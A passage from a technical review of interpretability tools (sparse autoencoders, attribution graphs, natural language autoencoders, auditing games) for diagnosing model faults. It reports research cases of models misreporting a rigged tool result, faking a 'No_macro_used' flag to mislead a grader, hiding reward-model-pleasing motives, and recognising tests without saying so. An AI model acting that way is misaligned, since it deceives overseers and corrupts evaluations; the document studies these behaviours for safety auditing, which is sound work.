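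Feature labels are often too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, and each apparent "say 'during'" feature covered only some contexts. Larger dictionaries make this worse because they split concepts more finely. A general feature can also fail to respond to cases that narrower features cover, so a feature for US cities might not respond to New York. If the invented shop found that its "already refunded" feature was inactive before a double refund, the model might still have represented the first refund through a narrower feature.

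Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues tested addition features on every pair of numbers up to 99 and found that they had mislabelled several by relying on example texts alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, when it actually represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Few concepts in customer service can be checked this completely.

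### Switching features off and on

Engineers test a feature's effect on behaviour much as they test a probe's direction, by altering the activations while the model runs. To switch off the "payment failed" feature in the example, they subtract (0, 1.5, 2) from the activation, which leaves (3.1, 4.0, −0.2). They can also raise a feature's strength, which is a form of steering. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

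Suppose the shop ran an open-weight model that requests a second refund in 23% of replays after a timeout. If the rate falls to 8% when engineers switch off the "payment failed" feature, but stays near 23% when they make equally large changes along random features, the "payment failed" direction probably contributes to the failure. This result doesn't show whether the label is accurate. The two directions in the example overlap, so removing the second also weakens the activation along the first. Very strong steering is also a problem because it produces activations that never occur in normal use.

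Some features respond to a concept but have little effect on what the model does about it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026 presents preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. Engineers could use this to choose which features to test first.

### Building an attribution graph

Steering tests one feature at a time. An attribution graph is meant to show the whole route from prompt to output. Ameisen and colleagues build one as follows:

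1. They train a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rebuilds an activation, but a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the MLP's computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. They substitute these features for all the MLPs, which gives a replacement model.
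3. For one prompt, they add the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs as error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the scaling factors that keep activations in range. The replacement now gives exactly the original output on that prompt.
4. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. With everything else frozen, this is the source's strength multiplied by a fixed weight.
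5. They prune the graph, keeping the features and connections with the most influence on the output.
6. They label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand and test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

Step 4 makes the graph easy to check with arithmetic. Suppose the "payment failed" feature has a strength of 2.5 and a weight of 0.4 on a later "issue refund" feature, so it adds 1.0. "First refund confirmed" subtracts 0.3 and the error terms add 0.5. The total input to "issue refund" is then 1.2, of which the 0.5 from the error terms is unexplained.

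Pruning makes the graph readable but leaves things out. These figures are for one acronym prompt. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from known features or prompt tokens, and counts everything that pruning removes as error.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
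| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

An attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku calculating 36 + 59 shows one group of features estimating the rough size of the sum while another determines that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size but calculated the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The separate paths seem real, though the graph did not predict every answer.

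### What the graphs leave out

Before it is adjusted for a particular prompt, the general replacement model accumulates small errors from layer to layer. The largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The error terms in step 3 make the outputs match exactly, but the graph doesn't explain where those errors come from. For one request to write malware, disguised with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused.

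A replacement model can produce the same output as the original through a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compared each feature's calculated influence on later features with the effect of switching it off in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change to both models, the effects were similar one layer later but increasingly diverged after that. Short paths through an attribution graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones.

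The original method also takes attention patterns as given. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that responds to text after "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model knew that B was right. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. This addition could be essential for the shop. If the model issued a second refund because it failed to attend to the first confirmation, the original graphs would miss that failure.

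Attribution graphs include only active features, so they would also omit an "already refunded" feature that should have been active but wasn't. Engineers can look for such features by comparing a failing prompt with a similar one that succeeds.

Anthropic's companion paper of March 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers had tried. Anthropic also said that understanding a graph took a person a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words. The shop has 20 double refunds a day without a timeout. At three hours each, studying their graphs would take 60 hours and might explain five of them. This estimate is optimistic because the shop's prompts run to thousands of tokens.

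Interpreting attribution graphs still takes expert work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the method to the open model Gemma 3 4B, and human experts derived the final circuits from the computed graphs. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* tries to automate this step, but its evidence comes only from short factual prompts on a model with 2 billion parameters.

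### Tracing faults in practice

The most developed work on real faults uses features without full attribution graphs. OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as wrong health advice, makes it misbehave much more widely. It compared GPT-4o's features before and after such training and found a "misaligned persona" feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that weakened most after the training and found several linked to a helpful assistant persona. Steering tests connected these features to good behaviour.

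This comparison needs an earlier, well-behaved version of the model, and the features that changed most are not necessarily the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore worked with a single model. They gave it the same prompt repeatedly and collected pairs of good and bad replies. For each feature they then estimated how much less likely the reply would have been if the feature had stayed at its average level:

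*δ* = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *a* is the activation, *ā* is its average over many prompts, and *d* is the feature's direction. The vector *g* gives the slope of the log-loss, which falls as the reply becomes more likely. If one more unit of a feature lowers the loss by 0.02 and the feature is 3 units above average, *δ* is 0.06. A feature scores highly only if it is unusually active and makes that reply more likely. The formula is an approximation, but it avoids running the model separately for each feature in a dictionary that typically has 2 million features.

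For each feature, Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtracted the score for the good reply from the score for the bad one and averaged the difference over all the pairs. They then steered with the top 100 features. They did this for a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs, and for a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both cases, the top 100 included more features that could change the behaviour than the 100 chosen by the older comparison did.

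The same feature ranked first both times. It responds to heated political argument, and steering with it increased misaligned replies by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These figures measure the feature's effect when amplified, which is not quite the same as its effect in the original replies. Steered replies were aggressive and often violent in tone, so a grader would probably call them misaligned whatever had caused the bad health advice. Suppressing features in the misaligned models is the more relevant test, and suppressing many of the top features did reduce the bad behaviour.

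Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) traced a fault in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a publicly released model. The model answered all 129 two-option questions in a test correctly, but only 62 when the user added a statement of harmful intent. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature and stopped the model from attending to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature raised the score to 120. This result is strong evidence about the mechanism, but suppressing the feature is hardly a repair, since a developer may not want the model to help such users.

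By late 2026, Anthropic was also using interpretability to investigate incidents outside the laboratory. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has invested significantly in this work, including on the cybersecurity incidents described earlier. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The next section covers a misreported tool result.

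### The dispute over usefulness

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* and gave SAE research lower priority. In one of the main tests, detecting harmful intent in users' messages, simple probes on raw activations did better than probes on SAE features, including on kinds of message absent from the training data. One likely reason is that an SAE discards part of each activation that a probe on raw activations can use.

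*Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary hosted at Stanford, discusses similar complaints from other critics, who say that training an SAE is more art than science and that SAEs did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, got better results on a version of GPT-4o. They note that the DeepMind team and another group found little or no benefit unless the probe used each feature's maximum across tokens. With that method, their SAE probes outperformed probes on raw activations. But they tested only linear probes, so an attention probe like those in the previous section might have done as well. When more computation was available, they preferred to ask the model about the property in a prompt and probe the resulting activations.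 Their SAE was also trained on about 144 billion tokens, which makes little sense for a single detector.

A better argument for SAEs is that they can suggest properties nobody has thought of, which detection tests don't measure. If someone can already name and label a property, they can train a probe to detect it. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAE features to search the training data of the open model Tulu 3 for accidental patterns. The search revealed that the model had learned to write "I hope it is correct" when given mathematics prompts in a particular format. Fomin's search for spurious cues in probes, described earlier, used features in the same way. In both cases, an ordinary test could then confirm the suspected pattern without the SAE.

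The evidence since then mostly supports this narrower role. Of the deployed detectors in the previous section, Rakuten's uses SAE features but doesn't beat a fine-tuned language model, and Google's reads raw activations. In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems. One of the paper's examples is the experiment described earlier in which, according to Nanda and colleagues, suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. This is good evidence that steering is useful, but a steering direction doesn't have to come from an SAE.

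Anthropic's team, which had done the most to develop attribution graphs, described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team's main aim used to be to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now prioritises work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Both teams still disagree with their critics about the value of looking inside models, but neither now treats a complete map of features as its main near-term goal.

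### What an operator can run, and the cost

Operators of open-weight models can start with published tools. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library for producing attribution graphs, which users can explore on the website Neuronpedia. The library also lets users set features to chosen values and observe the output, but it needs a model with ready-made transcoders. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) released free SAEs for one Llama and one Qwen chat model.

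An operator whose model has no transcoders can train them, for example with *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the computation needed for training on two open models. The prices here assume that an H100, a high-end graphics processor, costs $3 per hour.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
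| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 | $630 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 | $11,500 |

Each estimate covers one successful run and excludes failed attempts and staff time. Calculating a graph adds to the cost. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces image generators, took an average of 23 minutes per graph for one model and 46 for another on a single A100, an older processor. Times for language models will differ, but the hours an expert spends reading the graph will probably cost more than the processor time.

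For a fault like the double refund, leaving attribution graphs until last takes the least work. Engineers can run a published SAE on saved conversations with and without the failure, rank the features by how much their activations differ between the two groups, and steer with the top few in repeated replays. If the model has been fine-tuned on the operator's own data, they should first check how well the SAE reconstructs its activations, because a published SAE may not fit the altered model. A graph is worth an expert's time once these steps have narrowed the question to one decision in one short prompt.

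## Describing activations in plain language

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation directly into a few short paragraphs of English. By contrast, features from a sparse autoencoder need labels, and an attribution graph can take an expert hours to read. Anthropic introduced NLAs in May 2026 and uses them to examine its models before release. The paragraphs an NLA produces often contain invented details, so engineers have to check them by other means.

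### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation at a point in its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the two together to minimise the reconstruction loss:

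loss = average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²

Here *h* is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and *ĥ* is the reconstructed one. If *h* is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from a description, the squared error is 0.08. If it produces (1, 0) from a worse description, the error is 0.80.

The usual measure of an NLA's quality is the share of variance it explains, which is 1 minus the ratio of its loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a loss of 0.4, an NLA with a loss of 0.08 explains 80% of the variance.

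Training begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically brings the share of variance explained to 0.3–0.4.

The next stage uses reinforcement learning because the verbaliser samples its words at random, and the error can't be backpropagated through that sampling. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when the activation reconstructed from its description has a smaller squared error. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. For three Claude models, the share of variance explained rose to 0.6–0.8.

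The loss does not require readable text. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved, so the final method also penalises the verbaliser for drifting too far from the way it wrote after the warm start. To check for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with each altered version.

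### Activation oracles

An activation oracle also reads activations, but it answers a question about them, such as "Does this text express a positive sentiment?" Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* lists three kinds of training task. In the first, the model under study has a system prompt, such as an instruction to act like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about how that model tends to behave. In the second, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third, it predicts the text around the token the activation came from.

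An oracle suits engineers who already have a specific suspicion to check. If the invented shop ran an open-weight model, it could ask an oracle whether the order already had a refund. But unlike an NLA, which receives no question, an oracle may produce a plausible answer from hints in the question rather than from the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10% either way. One oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks. The researchers used a minimal training recipe, so better-trained oracles may be more reliable.

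### English prompts, Russian replies

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Without being given a question, the NLA produced descriptions suggesting that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. An engineer using an oracle would have had to think of that possibility and ask about it.

In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue, appeared in the user's message. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They then counted the mentions of languages in the descriptions for five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model wrote in it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbaliser was not just naming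 foreign languages at random.

The descriptions did not identify the cause. The researchers guessed that some fine-tuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. A model trained on such examples could learn to look for signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found examples like this. These examples are good evidence because they don't depend on the NLA, although retraining the model without them would be a more direct test.

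### The tool result that the model ignored

During the same pre-release audit, Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored what a tool returned. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although its system prompt required it to report results accurately.

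A trace would show that the tool returned 492 and the model answered 491, but not where 491 came from. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, then used that answer instead of the tool's result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which showed that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the question. When it wrote its reply, the model drew on both numbers, but more strongly on its own.

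The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph supports their account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't test their interpretation of the references to deception.

An operator without access to activations could test the first part by giving the model a sum too hard to do without the tool. If the model then reports the tool's rigged result, its own answer probably replaced the tool's in the earlier case.

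### Steering with an edited description

Engineers can also test a description by editing it. Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation at that point. This made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

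In another test, the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Steering the model with a description edited from "rewarded" to "penalized" produced more odd numbers than steering it with a random vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. But the original behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

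Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, interpret the test more cautiously. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. In that case, the test shows that the altered state affects the choice of number, but not that the state is a belief.

### Invented details

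Descriptions are more reliable about themes than about specifics. For a text on Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA correctly identified the subject but wrongly described the text as citing a particular chronicle. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) puts the accuracy of that NLA's claims at 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One model judge answered questions about a text, such as its topic or sentiment, using only the NLA's description. Another judge compared the description's claims with the text.

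| Model under study | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

Unsupported claims include those that the text neither states nor rules out, so not all of them are false, but many are plainly wrong. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description called him Kristopher Ellis and then Tracy Ellzell. Similarly, a description of the shop's conversations might be right that an order was refunded but wrong about which one.

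Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims recurring across tokens were more likely to be true. But neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text, so the verbaliser could repeat a mistake. The researchers tested only claims about the text because they could not check claims about the model's processing.

More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Anthropic's researchers found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models with the same recipe, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved.

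### What reconstruction rewards

Zhang and Turner tested how much reconstruction depends on the description being true. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B and warm-started one of them on deliberately false summaries written by Claude.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
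| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one made hardly any plausible claims. This is probably because even the false summaries usually quoted the end of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last token reached 0.67. The experiment covered one small model, and the Opus 4.6 NLA makes far more accurate claims, but it shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an NLA's claims are true.

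Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. For example, a description might link an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the link to those words is enough to rebuild the activation, the claim about the model's decision can be wrong without making the reconstruction worse.

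Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that a verbaliser's descriptions can become misleading without changing the loss. For example, if the verbaliser swapped the words "refund" and "kettle" throughout its descriptions and the reconstructor swapped them back, the loss would stay the same, but a human reader would be misled.

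Denamganaï also measured how well descriptions help a model judge tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. The judge had to pick the true account from a set that also included eight versions with one or two altered claims. On a scale where 0% means no better than with unrelated evidence and 100% means perfect, it scored 12% with descriptions from Qwen2.5 7B and about 25% with those from Gemma 3 12B. It scored 19% with an activation oracle's answers and at least 92% with the transcript.

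Operators usually have the transcript, so they need descriptions of activations mainly for information the transcript lacks. Denamganaï therefore also ran a version of the hint test described earlier. A linear probe could detect a hint's effect in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in ordinary behaviour. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked a stronger model to predict whether edits like this would change a behaviour. It did no better with NLA descriptions, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The NLA descriptions usually covered both the edited detail and the behaviour,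 but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and generated a description for each token. A model judge decided whether each description referred to an evaluation, and a single positive among the 50 marked the transcript as "aware". Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

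These figures come from the paper and from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which summarises it.

| Transcripts | Marked as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal Claude Code sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Claude.ai conversations whose users allowed training on them | Under 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the model never mentioned being tested. Two of the 50 Claude Code sessions were flagged, both about designing evaluations, and the researchers treated this 4% rate as a rough noise level. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test. But the 95% interval for 2 out of 50 is about 0.5% to 14%, so rates just above 5% may not differ from the rate in real use.

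Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers tried three manipulations that should change its belief and checked whether the measure moved as expected:

1. They compared tests with real use, as in the table.
2. They steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. Measured awareness rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried.
3. They had Claude make the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11, although several of the differences could be noise.

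Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to these manipulations in the same way. The judge counted the excerpt "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but it could reflect a familiar format without any belief about being tested. The verbaliser is also a language model that may have learned about the benchmark in training, so it could have made the connection itself. The steering test avoids differences in format, but the added vector may simply introduce the concept of a test, which the verbaliser then describes.

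The percentages depend on the rule that a transcript counts as aware if the judge flags even one of its 50 descriptions, and they don't measure how strongly a model believes it is being tested. If the judge flagged 0.5% of descriptions at random, 22% of transcripts would count as aware. The rule can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the written reasoning did, because the model's remark about being tested took up only a small part of a long reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions.

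Descriptions have also suggested that models reason about graders without saying so. In a training task that prohibited macros, Claude Mythos Preview used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The descriptions presented this as a way to mislead a grader. The false label is visible in the code, but the evidence for the model's motive comes from the descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers later used NLAs to find apparent reasoning about a grader during the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

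### Cost and newer versions

For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors and raised the share of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. At the previous section's price of $3 per processor-hour, this stage would cost about $1,700, not counting the warm start. Operators of the four models with a released NLA can skip this expense.

Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it generates about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing every token of a 3,000-token conversation would take 1.5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Engineers therefore have to choose which activations to describe.

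If the shop ran one of these open models, it could take a day's 20 double refunds that happened without a timeout and describe the activations at each of the last ten tokens before the second refund call. That takes 200 descriptions, or about 100,000 tokens. The engineers would compare them with descriptions from conversations in which the agent noticed the first refund. If "already refunded" recurred only when the agent had noticed, they could test the difference by adding a reminder of the first refund to the end of the prompt.

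An operator that has fine-tuned its model may not need a new NLA. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of the models they were trained on, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. The paper also used NLAs to describe the difference between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models. For most models trained to conceal a word, this recovered the word.

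Researchers are also trying to produce more accurate descriptions with less compute. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters described the activations of larger models better than verbalisers built from those models did. Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task so that it uses the description to remove noise from an activation. This limited the growth of unsupported claims while keeping much of the gain in useful information.

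Bazzani and Mossing fed activations from many layers and from earlier tokens to the verbaliser. For the last 50 training steps, they also rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate, but using the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. To process long transcripts with less compute, they averaged neighbouring activations before describing them. Averaging made it easier to detect that a model had fabricated information over a long passage, but harder to find a secret word that showed up mainly at one token.

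Longer training can also make an NLA less useful. In the experiments, scores on all the evaluations improved during the first 100 steps, but some later declined even though reconstruction kept improving. Neither longer training nor the new designs made the descriptions better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. To find out, engineers still have to remove the hint and run the model again.

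## Tests of whether the tools help investigators

An interpretability tool can give accurate output without helping anyone find a fault. To measure whether it helps, researchers run an auditing game, in which they train a fault into a model so that they know what there is to find. They then give the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is, some with the tool and some without it, and compare how often each group finds the fault.

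### Anthropic's game of 2025

For its 2025 game, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive of doing whatever it believed reward models (models that score replies during training) would rate highly. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the training began with documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

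Four teams investigated the model, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. Three had the weights and samples of the training data, and all three found the motive. The fourth had only API access, as the invented shop does, and failed despite a long effort. One technique that worked was having the model write the user's next message. Anthropic had trained it to keep the secret when replying as the assistant, but not when writing as a user. Researchers also found sparse autoencoder features related to the motive that were active even on harmless questions.

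The game suggests that access matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the data, because the successful teams had both. Only one team was in the API condition, so its skill or luck could also explain part of the difference.

### Repeating the game with agents

Human teams can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, therefore used AI agents as investigators. A single agent found the hidden motive in 13% of attempts and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Much of that gain could come from making more attempts, since four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would succeed at least once 43% of the time. Anthropic had used this game while developing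 the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same game to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in English. Their investigator was an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. The agent could always talk to the target model, and in some runs it also had an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search tool for the training data. To win, it had to establish that the target knew its odd habits matched documented biases of reward models, rather than just list the habits.

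Anthropic reports that agents without access to training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read NLA descriptions of this as a case of "known reward model biases". Agents didn't find significantly more habits with the NLA, but it helped them connect the habits to a common cause.

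Access to training data changed the results in an unexpected way:

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|
| None | More wins |
| All stages | More wins |
| First stage only, which contained the invented documents | No benefit |

Agents with only the first stage's data did better than agents with data from every stage. They often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents with all the data seemed to assume the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

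Two choices in the test's design favoured the NLA. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias, and NLAs trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models. An engineer with an unexplained fault wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which helps tools that produce such evidence, though the change seems fair. Even with these advantages, agents without training data failed at least 85% of the time.

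### AuditBench

A single target model can't show whether a tool works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 targets from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of implanting it (conversations that demonstrate it or made-up documents that describe it) with two ways of training the model not to disclose it.

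The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and had at most one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses, and a model judge checked whether any described the hidden behaviour. Each result in this table covers 896 runs, 16 per target.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
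| Writing the user's messages, automated | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, operated by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the target continue raw text outside the chat format, and prefilling fixes the first words of its reply. In the automated versions, another model writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns the results to the agent.

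The gains of 16 to 23 points from automation are probably real, but differences of a few points mean little because the runs cover only 14 behaviours. The success rates are also generous, since a run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success.

Interpretability tools did less well. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five, including sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, with the same training against disclosure, they made little difference. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. On the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat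 by more than 2.1 points.

The choice of prompts may partly explain this. Three of the five interpretability tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, and a behaviour that appears only in particular conversations may barely show up in those activations. An operator who already has a failing conversation can apply the tools to it, so these results may understate how much the tools would help that operator.

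For some behaviours, the right tool made a large difference. One set of models became sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On one version, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with activation oracles. It did so in 15 runs each with automated prefilling and automated text completion, neither of which requires access to activations. Another set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and none of the interpretability tools helped the agent identify this. When the target had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the target treated them with how it treated others.

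### Why good evidence goes unused

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator by having a judge check whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. They report that tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results.

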